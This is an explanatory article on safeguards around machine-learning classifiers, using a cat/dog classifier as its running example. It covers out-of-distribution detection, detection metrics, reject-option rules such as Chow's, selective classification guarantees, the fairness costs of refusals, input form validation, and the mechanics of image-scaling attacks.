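# Input and output checks for machine learning classifiers

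## Fixed label sets and the inputs that do not fit them

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each input one label from a list. Its developers set the list before deployment and the model cannot add to it, so the list is a closed label set. The model returns a label even when none on the list is right for the input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, describes a model for English restaurant reviews that receives text in Hungarian. Both cases break the closed-world assumption that inputs in use will come from the same source as the training data.

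Engineers therefore put checks around the model. They can inspect an input's form before the model runs, measure how much the input differs from the training data, let the system decline to answer, rule out implausible answers, or limit how much an answer reveals. All these checks make mistakes on ordinary inputs, and an attacker who knows about a check can often get around it.

Most of what follows uses an invented example. A developer trains a classifier on photographs of pets, with two labels, "cat" and "dog". A user then sends it a scanned invoice.

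### From an input to a label

A scanned invoice reaches a cat-and-dog classifier as a grid of numbers, just as a photograph does. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers to produce one raw score per label, called a logit. Training raised the "cat" logit relative to the "dog" logit on pictures of cats and did the reverse on pictures of dogs. The training set had no invoices, so training did not target any particular scores for them.

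A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the logits into shares of a whole, the model applies a formula called softmax, which for label k is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

where z_k is the logit for label k and K is the number of labels. Suppose the invoice produces logits of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Then exp(5) is 148.41 and exp(1) is 2.72, the two add up to 151.13, and the share for "cat" is 148.41 / 151.13 = 0.982. The share for "dog" is 0.018. The model returns the label with the largest share, "cat", and that largest share is its confidence.

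The shares sum to one because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. With only two labels and no term for "neither", the share for "cat" can fall only if the share for "dog" rises, and the confidence cannot drop below 0.5. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of −20 and −24 give the same 0.982 as 5 and 1. If low logits for both labels were a sign that the picture shows no pet, the softmax output would not show it.

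The invoice might not get a high confidence. Logits of 1.2 and 1.0, for example, would give 0.55. But the confidence only compares the two labels with each other, so one label scores higher even if neither applies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument with the example of a cat/dog classifier given a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier may label the picture confidently if it happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, even though an aeroplane looks like neither.

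A developer can add a third label, "other", for inputs that fit neither of the first two. Li and colleagues tried this with a standard image network, which they trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network handled bottles and cans well, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra label is therefore reasonable when the developer can collect good samples of the stray inputs that will arrive, for instance if half of them are invoices. Out-of-distribution detection is meant for the remaining cases. According to RBC Borealis, it assumes that the odd inputs are varied and rare, and that nobody knows their details in advance.

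### Six kinds of troublesome input

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. This division is too coarse for deciding what to do with an input. The table divides the cat/dog classifier's problem inputs into narrower categories.

| Kind | Example | Is a correct label in the set? | Sensible first response |
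|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | An image file that broke off halfway through the upload | Unknown until the file is whole | Repair it, or ask for it again |
| Ambiguous | A pet so far from the camera that it could be either animal | Yes, but the picture does not settle which | Refuse, or pass it to a person |
| Covariate-shifted | A cat in an infrared picture from a night camera | Yes | Answer, if the model still gets such pictures right |
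| New-class | The scanned invoice | No | Refuse |
| Meaningless noise | Static from a camera with a broken sensor | No | Refuse, and raise an alarm about the camera |
| Adversarial | A dog photo with small pixel changes that someone chose so that the model returns "cat" | Yes | Raise an alarm |

An input from a new class has no correct label in a fixed label set. Many papers call this a semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats it as a separate axis from covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but leaves their correct labels in the set. A driving system trained without any images of bicycles needs a detector for semantic shift. At night, the same system may encounter only familiar objects and still perform worse because of covariate shift. An infrared picture of a bicycle would combine both shifts.

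Researchers disagree about how to classify adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues list them under covariate shift. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a source of errors on in-distribution data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives them their own category because someone made the change with malicious intent and tried to keep it imperceptible. The last choice seems the most useful for building a check, because an attacker, unlike sensor noise, searches for the pixels that flip an answer. RBC Borealis also points out that malicious inputs lie very close to real data by design, which makes them hard to catch with a detector that looks for strange images.

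How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. Gorbett and Blanchard's *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to the model. Such an attacker can calculate which changes to an input move the logits most. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and study the model's answers.

### Where the kinds run into each other

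Whether a wolf is a new-class input depends on what the developer meant by "dog", so no measurement of the picture can settle it. For a veterinary practice that files pet photos, a wolf fits neither label and the system should refuse to classify it, but for a camera that keeps dog-like animals away from a henhouse, "dog" is a good answer.

People who build test sets face the same difficulty and mostly remove the doubtful pictures. Gorbett and Blanchard controlled for wolves where the training classes included dogs. For a model with ten classes, they took OOD pictures from a related dataset of 100 classes and kept only 74 of those classes, dropping the ones too similar to the ten. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, removed 1,203 images from one OOD dataset because they overlapped with the training classes. This is sound practice for a benchmark, since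 wrong labels would make the scores meaningless, but published scores therefore leave out some of the inputs a deployed detector is most likely to get wrong. The benchmark does keep a group of "near" OOD inputs, which show objects broadly similar to the training classes, separate from "far" ones such as digits and textures. For the cat/dog model, a fox would be a near input and the invoice a far one.

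Li and colleagues count a move from natural images to cartoons as covariate shift, because the label stays the same. A classifier trained on pet photographs should therefore label a cartoon cat "cat", even though the cartoon comes from a different source. Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that a classifier should still label a blurry dog "dog", and they count such pictures as in-distribution when they evaluate a detector. Under this rule, a detector that rejects the cartoon has made an error, even though it correctly detected that the picture is unusual.

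As blur or glare increases, covariate shift gradually becomes meaningless noise, and any line between them is a choice. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test pictures of a ten-class dataset by increasing factors. The model classified 93.7% of the original pictures correctly, 80.4% at a factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. At a factor of two, a detector that rejected every brightened picture would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one it stopped. At a factor of four, they ask whether one washed-out picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog.

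Out-of-model-scope detection is a proposal to check whether the model's answer to an input is wrong, instead of whether the input is out of distribution. This seems right for covariate shift, where a check should accept a shifted picture that the model labels correctly and reject an ordinary picture that it labels wrongly. The change matters less for new-class inputs, such as an invoice given to a classifier with no invoice label. Every answer to such an input is wrong, so it should be rejected under either approach.

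Both labels are true of a photo that shows a cat and a dog. Such photos may well occur in the training data, so the input is in-distribution. Logits of 3 and 3 would give a confidence of 0.5, but an invoice might get the same score. Li and colleagues measured this confusion on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, where many pictures contain several of the labelled things. The models' uncertainty was much higher on these pictures than on other in-distribution ones. When Li and colleagues used that uncertainty to tell these pictures from new-class inputs, it ranked them correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Refusing the photo of the cat and dog would be a poor response anyway, since cropping it into two photos would fix the problem.

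*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that even inputs with the same type of shift can need different treatment. For example, an operator may want to clean up one picture, discard another and retrain the model on a third, but most detectors only accept or reject each input.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector of this kind consists of a score and a threshold. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, S(x) measures how strange input x is, λ is the threshold, and the detector rejects x if S(x) ≥ λ. Some papers reverse the score so that a high value means "familiar", but the logic is the same. There are many ways to compute S. Suppose some detector has scored ten inputs to the cat/dog classifier from 0 to 100.

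| In-distribution input | Score | OOD input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 5 | Fox | 25 |
| Dog in a park | 10 | Teddy bear | 50 |
| Cat asleep in a box | 30 | Bicycle | 70 |
| Wet dog | 35 | House number | 80 |
| Black cat in deep shade | 60 | Scanned invoice | 90 |

With the threshold at 45, the detector wrongly rejects the black cat, one of five in-distribution inputs, for a false alarm rate of 20%. It also wrongly accepts the fox, one of five OOD inputs. A higher threshold would accept the black cat but also the teddy bear. No threshold gets all ten right, because the scores of the two groups overlap.

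To compare detectors at one threshold, researchers commonly choose the threshold at which each detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. This share is the miss rate at 95%, published as FPR@95. In the toy list, accepting four of the five pets would give only 80%, so the threshold has to rise above 60 to accept all five. The detector then also accepts the fox and the teddy bear, so the miss rate is 40%. On a large test set, the same rule fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. A service that receives 10,000 genuine pet photos a day would wrongly reject about 500 of them, even if the detector caught every invoice.

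AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher strangeness score than a random in-distribution one. *In or Out?* (2023) gives the usual rule that a tie counts as half. The toy list has 25 such pairs. The invoice, the house number and the bicycle each outscore all five pets, the teddy bear outscores four and the fox two, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random guessing would give about 0.5. A detector can have a good AUROC and still do poorly at the threshold an operator uses, so it helps to look for both results.

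FPR@95 stands for the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, so a false positive is an invoice that gets an answer. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, counts anomalous inputs as positive, so a false positive is a clean input that the detector flags. Under this second convention, the threshold must be set so that the detector flags at least 95% of the OOD inputs. In the toy list, the detector must then flag the fox, at 25, and at that threshold it also rejects three of the five pets. This gives the same detector an FPR@95 of 60% on the same ten inputs, instead of 40% under the first convention.

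In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) criticize papers for citing one another while switching, without saying so, between two calculations of FPR95 that differ in which class is treated as positive. They propose separate names, FPR95-ID and FPR95-OOD. If a paper uses neither name, readers have to check which class it treats as positive before comparing its figures with those in other papers. AUROC does not have this problem, since swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

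### Why nobody can write down the valid inputs

Programmers were checking inputs long before neural networks existed, but a classifier cannot borrow their methods. For example, a booking form can require a date to be written as four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits, with a month from 1 to 12 and a day that exists in that month. This rule is complete, so a short program can apply it to any string and return yes or no, and two programmers who disagree about a string can check it against the rule.

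*The Tower of Babel*, the home page of the LangSec school of security research, gives a general method for checking inputs. Programmers should treat the valid inputs as a formal language, defined by a grammar, and write the input-handling code as a recognizer for that language. One LangSec slogan is "Full Recognition Before Processing!", meaning that the program should establish that the whole input is valid before it acts on any part of it.

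For the cat/dog classifier, this method can check the file but not what the image shows. A grammar can define a valid image file, and a form check can require a certain size and number of colour channels, but the scanned invoice passes both. The developer would also need a grammar of cat pictures, which does not exist.

In Zhang and colleagues' mathematical definition, a distribution is OOD, roughly, if it puts nearly all its probability in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Applying this to the invoice would require knowing the probability of every possible picture under the process that produced the training photos, but we only have a sample of photos from that process. Guérin and colleagues conclude that the only unambiguously in-distribution inputs are the training data themselves.

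Dario and colleagues observe that this lack of a specification is usually the reason for using machine learning at all. But for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft, they were able to specify part of what counts as valid input. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, its roll had to stay within 10 degrees either way, and four more ranges covered its remaining angles. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images in the existing training set met these rules. Engineers can verify and certify rules of this type, which is a considerable advantage in aviation. But the rules cover the aircraft's position and attitude, so they could not detect the fog, blur and noise that Dario and colleagues added to the test pictures.

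## When refusing to answer is better than guessing

A label that the cat/dog classifier gives to an invoice does harm only if something follows from it. The case for putting checks around a classifier therefore concerns the whole system, and it rests on five premises:

1. Deployed systems receive inputs that lie outside their task.
2. A model with a closed label set labels those inputs anyway.
3. The model's confidence does not reliably expose them.
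4. Other software, or a person, acts on the label.
5. A wrong action can cost more than a refusal.

If all five premises hold, the system should sometimes return no answer, and it needs a reason to refuse other than its own confidence. The second premise follows from how softmax works, and some survey evidence supports the first and fourth. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to choose the five most common problems with models in production. Seventeen chose OOD data, and 19 chose silent failure, which means a wrong output with no error or warning. The participants came through LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry, but these problems clearly do occur in production.

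Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the application. A phone that puts a picture in the wrong album does its owner little harm, so a guess may well be better than a refusal there. The third premise needs the most argument, because if it were false, a confidence threshold would be a sufficient check.

### High confidence in unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that people can't recognize but that networks classify with high confidence. They used one network that classifies handwritten digits and another, AlexNet, that classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their program started from random pixels, changed some of them at random and ran the result through the network. It kept any image that scored higher for some class than every earlier image had, then made further changes to it.

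In fewer than 50 rounds, each run of the search found, for every digit, an unrecognisable image that the digit network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with this kind of noise. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then let the program build images from regular patterns with symmetry and repetition, and the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Some of these images had some features of their class. The "starfish" image, for example, had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, which was apparently enough to distinguish it from the other 999 classes.

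AlexNet was harder to fool on its many dog and cat classes than on the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either the network had seen more pictures of dogs and cats, or the many similar breeds competed for softmax probability. If the second explanation is right, a model with only two labels would not have this protection.

A scanned invoice has not gone through any such search, so these figures do not measure how often stray inputs get high confidence by accident. They also come from networks that are more than a decade old. However, there is a more general result that does not depend on a particular network.

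ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if almost any input to a network built with ReLU is multiplied by a factor, the network's confidence approaches 1 as that factor grows.

This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. When an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. Suppose that in this region the "cat" logit is 2α + 1 and the "dog" logit is 1.5α + 3. At α = 4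 both are 9 and the confidence is 0.5. At α = 10 they are 21 and 18, which gives 0.953, and at α = 20 they are 41 and 33, which gives 0.9997.

The theorem requires that no region give two labels identical weights and that the inputs have no upper limit. Hein and colleagues consider the first condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever break it. Pixel values do have an upper limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, including the invoice. It is a closer fit for a classifier of payment records, where an amount can be arbitrarily large.

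Where the theorem does apply, a confidence threshold cannot catch the distant inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before softmax, doesn't help because the gap between the logits still grows without limit. The overconfidence also depends on how the network computes its logits. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, which computes them from distances to the training examples, gives every label nearly equal probability far from the data. They also trained ordinary networks to have low confidence on noise images, and confidence then fell on unrelated pictures too, but this method requires choosing the noise in advance.

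The search and the theorem establish the third premise as used in the argument, that a high score is no evidence that an input belongs to the task. They don't give the probability that an invoice scores 0.982.

### The price of an error and the price of a refusal

The usual rule for when to refuse comes from work on machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) considered characters distorted by wear and noise, gave a weight to each possible outcome, including a refusal, and looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected loss. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution and describes a simple case in which a correct answer has zero loss, every error has the same loss, and a refusal has a smaller, nonzero loss.

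Let an error cost 1 and a refusal cost d. Let p be the posterior of the top label, meaning the probability that this label is correct given the input. If the system answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. If it refuses, the cost is d. Answering is at least as cheap when

1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − d.

No other label could do better than the top one, because none is more likely to be correct. The rule takes the option with the lower expected loss for each input, so it also has the lowest average loss over all inputs.

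Suppose a misfiled record costs a veterinary practice €20 to correct, and having a receptionist check the photo costs €2. Then d is 2/20, or 0.1, and the system should answer only if p is at least 0.9. At p = 0.85, an answer would cost €3 on average, so the system refuses even though "cat" is probably right. With two labels, p is always at least 0.5, so the system would never refuse if a refusal cost half as much as an error.

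It is often hard to say how much worse an error is than a refusal, for example how many unnecessary handovers to the driver are as bad as one wrong decision by an autopilot. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare Chow's formulation with two others that need no such number. In one, the operator sets a maximum error rate for the answers given, and the classifier answers as many inputs as it can within that limit. In the other, the operator sets the share of inputs that must get an answer, and the classifier makes as few errors as possible. They prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks inputs by the expected loss from answering and refuses those above a threshold, choosing at random for ties where necessary. An operator can therefore specify whichever number is easiest to state.

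### Why the invoice gets through

Chow's rule works well on a photo of a pet too far away to identify. If the classifier's confidence is 0.55, the expected loss from answering is 0.45, far above the 0.1 loss from refusing, so the system refuses. But the rule fails on an invoice that the classifier labels "cat" with confidence 0.982. The rule gives an expected loss of 0.018, so the system accepts the label, although the actual loss is 1 because the label is wrong.

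Chow's rule needs correct posterior probabilities, but a softmax value is only an estimate of one. Chow assumed that the designer had adequate statistics on the characters and the noise. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

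Better estimates would not be enough to handle the invoice, because even a perfect posterior for the cat/dog task gives the probability of "cat" assuming the picture shows a cat or a dog. Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the system cannot tell which label is right, from outlier rejection, where no label is right. Chow's threshold is optimal for ambiguity rejection. For outlier rejection, the probabilities of the known labels would have to add up to less than one, with the remainder assigned to "none of these".

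Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out what the best rule would be if OOD inputs also arrive. Let answering an OOD input cost 1 and refusing it cost nothing. The system should then answer if

r(x) + (π / (1 − π)) · g(x) < d

where r(x) is the chance of an error if x belongs to the task, π is the share of OOD inputs among everything that arrives, and g(x) is the number of times likelier x is to come from the OOD source than from the in-distribution one. If π is zero, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains.

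For the invoice, r(x) is 0.018. If one input in 100 is OOD, π / (1 − π) is 1/99, and the left-hand side passes 0.1 when g(x) exceeds about 8. An invoice should be far more than eight times as likely to appear among stray uploads as in a collection of pet photos, so the system would refuse it. An ordinary picture of a cat has a g(x) near zero and still gets its label.

But g(x) requires both distributions, and nobody knows either. Franc, Prusa and Paplham replace the unknown quantities with two scores, one from a method that is good at spotting likely mistakes and one from a method that is good at spotting OOD inputs. In their experiments, this combination consistently outperformed existing single-score methods. The result is also a good reason to treat the two kinds of refusal as separate engineering problems.

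### Guarantees for the answers that remain

A selective classifier is a model with a rule for refusing to answer. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those answers. If the cat/dog system receives 100 photos, answers 80 and gets 4 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a system can avoid nearly all errors by answering almost nothing.

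*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for choosing a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate on answered inputs below a target. The user sets the target and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. The method sorts a set of labelled examples by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and uses the number of errors above it to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. It continues this binary search with δ divided among the rounds.

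The experiments set δ to 0.001 and measured results on held-out examples. In the "top five" task, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels.

| Task and network | Target error | Inputs answered | Error on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes (VGG-16) | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet, top five (ResNet-50) | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |
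| ImageNet, one label (ResNet-50) | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, one label (ResNet-50) | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, one label (ResNet-50) | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

The error stayed below the target in all five cases, but the system sometimes had to refuse a large share of inputs. To keep errors under 2% with a single label on ImageNet, it had to refuse about three pictures in four. The networks date from the mid-2010s, and a more accurate one should be able to answer more often. The method makes no assumptions about the network.

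The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the later inputs come independently from the same distribution. Suppose a service with the 2% guarantee answers 5,900 of 10,000 pet photos, with at most 118 errors. If it also receives 500 invoices, which the guarantee does not cover, and all of them pass the threshold, up to 618 of its 6,400 answers could be wrong, or nearly 10%.

Even without stray inputs, practical systems fall short of what refusal could achieve. A model that is right on 90% of inputs could in principle answer exactly those and make no errors. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) attribute the shortfall to inherently ambiguous inputs, models too weak for the task, confidence scores that rank some wrong answers above right ones, small samples, and changed conditions.

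They found that common calibration methods, which adjust confidence values to match observed accuracy, barely help a selective classifier because these methods rarely change the order of the inputs. If three pictures go from 0.98, 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.90, 0.84 and 0.72, a system that refuses the lowest third still refuses the same picture. Calibration does matter under Chow's rule with a fixed penalty d for refusing, because the system then refuses any input with confidence below 1 − d. At d = 0.1, it would refuse one of the three pictures before calibration and two after. To make fewer errors at a given coverage, the developer needs a score that ranks the inputs differently.

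### When the inputs change

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability (2025)* tested selective classifiers, which can refuse to answer, on CIFAR-10 images with five increasing levels of corruption and on cancer-detection images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. As the images differed more from the training data, the classifiers fell further below the best achievable tradeoff between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs answered. Refusals no longer filtered out the hard inputs, and the models made wrong predictions with high confidence. This is a problem because operators would like to rely on refusals when conditions change.

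*Certify or Refuse (2026)* tries to extend the guarantees to a new setting, where the developer has only unlabelled inputs, using labelled data from the old one. The developer wants to limit errors while still answering a minimum share of inputs. A policy that refuses everything does not qualify, because the method assigns it infinite risk. The method assumes that the same input has the same expected error in both settings, and that no kind of input is more common in the new setting than in the old by more than a fixed factor. These assumptions may be reasonable for a clinic with a different mix of patients. The invoice violates the second assumption because invoices never occurred in the old setting.

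According to *Learning When to Stop (2026)*, earlier hardness results rule out learning under arbitrary distribution shift if the classifier must answer every input and nothing is assumed about the structure of the problem. Letting the classifier abstain makes learning possible without such assumptions. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason for allowing refusals, but the guarantee may be of little use if the shift is large and the system refuses most inputs.

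### What refusals cost

Somebody has to deal with the refused inputs. If the cat/dog service refused three in four of its 10,000 daily photos, the share refused in the stricter ImageNet experiment, reviewing them at half a minute each would take more than 60 hours of work a day. Reviewers make mistakes too, and the penalty d for refusing should account for those. It should also rise as the queue grows, whereas Chow's rule treats it as fixed. A service with limited staff may do better to refuse a fixed share of photos that its staff can handle and accept the resulting error rate.

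*Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* models a form of abstention in which the reviewer who takes over does not see the classifier's prediction. This keeps a bad prediction from misleading the reviewer, but it also means the reviewer has no prediction to start from.

Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* notes that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups under-represented in the data, so abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups and may even lower accuracy for those already worst off. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning (2026)* adds that evaluations usually compare only broad groups and overlook smaller subgroups.

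Refusing doubtful cases can make a group's results worse. For example, a model that classifies birds may rely partly on the background, which misleads it when a waterbird is photographed on land. If the evidence from the bird is only slightly stronger than the evidence from the background, the model is right but has low confidence, so the system refuses to answer. If the background evidence is much stronger, the model is confident that the bird is a landbird, and the system gives that wrong answer.

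In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested refusal on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, using three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They set one threshold to answer about 80% of the inputs. Their first score was the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, which with two labels ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does. Coverage, the share of inputs answered, was 13.3 to 22.0 percentage points lower for the least-answered group than overall. When they swapped the backgrounds behind the same birds, the margin changed.

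Using the highest logit alone reduced these gaps to between 4.0 and 6.2 points and raised the overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points, which might be acceptable. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 categories in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one of the three models it did not narrow the gap. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to a score evens out the refusals, so a fairer score should at least work better than adding noise. The highest logit did not meet that standard for the same model on NICO++.

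The groups in these experiments are birds and backgrounds, and the gaps may be different sizes for groups of people. But the experiments show that an operator who looks only at overall accuracy and coverage can miss a large difference between groups. It seems sensible to measure both for each group that matters, and again whenever the score changes.

Another objection is that a system may refuse unusual inputs that the model could have handled. *Know When to Abstain (2025)* gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats that receives paintings of cats, which it may well label correctly. The seriousness of the loss depends on d, the penalty for a refusal when a wrong answer counts as 1. In the brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the model still classified 80.4% of the pictures correctly at twice the original brightness, so answering has an expected penalty of 0.196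 per picture. If the system cannot tell the correct answers from the wrong ones, it should refuse them all at d = 0.1 and answer them all at d = 0.25. The objection is strongest where refusals do serious harm and errors do little, and an operator can test it by labelling a sample of the refused inputs.

### What the rest of the system receives

A refusal helps only if the program that receives it can detect it. A program written to handle only "cat" or "dog" may crash on an empty answer, or silently replace it with a default label, which is another guess. Abdelkader and colleagues propose that models report their results through the status codes that web services already use. Code 200 would accompany a normal answer and its explanation, and code 500 would signal a problem such as an invalid input or an adversarial attack. In their survey, 19 of the 30 participants said they learned from user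 feedback that a model was going wrong, so an explicit signal would be an improvement.

By convention, code 500 means a server fault, and many programs respond to it by resending the request, so the invoice would come back until the program gave up. A separate code for "no answer", with a reason attached, would let the next program send an ambiguous photo to a person, ask for a damaged file again and put an invoice in another queue. The OOD check they describe is a threshold on the largest softmax value. At 0.982 the invoice would pass most such thresholds, and the next program would receive "cat" with code 200.

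## Checking the form of an input before the model sees it

A form check inspects a file so that the system can report damage. It applies rules on type, size, range, encoding and consistency, and does not analyze what the input depicts.

### From the upload to the model

Suppose a user uploads a dog photo to the cat/dog service. The check runs in this order:

1. The server authenticates the sender and refuses anything over a size limit. These tests come first because they are cheap. The limit has to cover the image's declared dimensions as well as the file, since a small PNG file of a single colour can unpack into 20,000 × 20,000 pixels, or 1.2 gigabytes.
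2. A hardened parser decodes the file. The parser is the code that turns bytes into pixels, and a bug in it may let an attacker run commands on the server. A hardened one accepts few formats, runs where it can reach nothing else, and stops at the first error.
3. The program verifies the type, dimensions and range of the decoded data. With decimal numbers it must also look for "not a number", a special value that slips past a rule such as "reject if below 0 or above 1" because both comparisons come out false.
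4. It converts the data to one canonical form, so that the same content always reaches the model in the same representation. Many phones, for example, store a photo sideways and add a tag for the rotation. A decoder that ignores the tag gives the model a dog standing on a wall.
5. It tests relations between fields, such as a total against its parts.
6. It passes on exactly the data it has checked. If the model's program downloads the photo a second time from the user's link, the user can swap the file in between.

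Converting an input can make it fail a check it passed earlier. One standard text conversion turns a single Arabic ligature into 18 characters, so the program should check the length again after converting. The table gives short rule sets for three kinds of input, with example limits.

| | Photo for the cat/dog model | Text message | Record of network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 10 MB and 4 million pixels | At most 2,000 bytes | At most 1 KB |
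| Decoding | JPEG or PNG, one frame | Valid UTF-8 | Exactly the expected columns |
| Type and range | Three colour channels, values 0 to 255 | No control characters except line breaks | Packet count a whole number, at least 1 |
| Canonical form | Rotation applied, one colour space, 224 × 224 | One Unicode normal form | Sizes in bytes, times in seconds |
| Relations | Decoded size equals declared size | Stated length equals actual length | Total bytes = packets × mean packet size |

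A rule that checks an exact relation should allow for rounding. Three packets with 500 bytes in total have a mean size of 166.67 bytes. If the recording software rounds this to 167, multiplying it by three gives 501, and a strict rule rejects an ordinary record. Rounding changes the mean by at most half a byte, so the rule should allow a difference of half a byte per packet.

### Rules learned from data

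Some models read hundreds of columns, and writing rules for all of them by hand is slow. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a system at Google that looks for anomalies in the data fed to such models by comparing it with a schema, which lists the expected columns and the values each may take. Hundreds of product teams used the system on several petabytes of data a day.

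A tool can draft the schema by examining existing data. For example, it might infer from a clinic's records that "species" is always "cat" or "dog" and that weights range from 0.4 to 71 kilograms. It would then report a record for a rabbit as an anomaly. According to TensorFlow (2018), developers using its tool then either correct the data or, if the new value is legitimate, update the schema. *Deequ: Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* describes how Amazon's Deequ similarly suggests constraints based on a profile of the dataset.

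Learned limits can produce many false alarms. Suppose a tool sets each column's limits at the smallest and largest of 999 training values. A new value from the same source has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the smallest of all 1,000 values and the same chance of being the largest, so it falls outside the limits with probability 2/1,000. If a record has 200 independent columns, the chance that an ordinary record breaks at least one limit is 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33%. It therefore makes sense to widen the learned limits using knowledge of the subject, and to reject a record only for impossible values. Learned limits can also miss bad values. If a clinic's software records missing weights as −1 in the training data, the learned range will include −1 and the check will accept it.

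A schema must also match the model's training data. According to TensorFlow, its tools can help find bugs such as a reused model whose inputs are preprocessed differently from its training data. For example, a network trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 may receive values from 0 to 255. Both ranges are valid for storing images, so only a rule written for that network would catch the mistake.

### One file, two pictures

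If software changes an input after the check, the model classifies an input that was never checked. Image scaling is the clearest example. Many networks accept only one size of picture, often 224 × 224 pixels, so software shrinks larger photos first. In nearest-neighbour scaling, each pixel of the small picture is a copy of one pixel of the large picture. A reduction from 896 × 896 to 224 × 224 keeps one pixel in sixteen (50,176 of 802,816). Someone who controls those pixels can determine the entire small picture, even if the rest of the large picture shows something else.

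*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced image-scaling attacks, and *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explained why they work. If the software shrinks each side of an image by a factor of β and reads a window σ pixels wide for each output pixel, at most σ²/β² of the original's pixels influence the result. At β = 4, this limit is 1/16 for nearest-neighbour scaling (σ = 1) and 1/4 for a common form of bilinear scaling (σ = 2).

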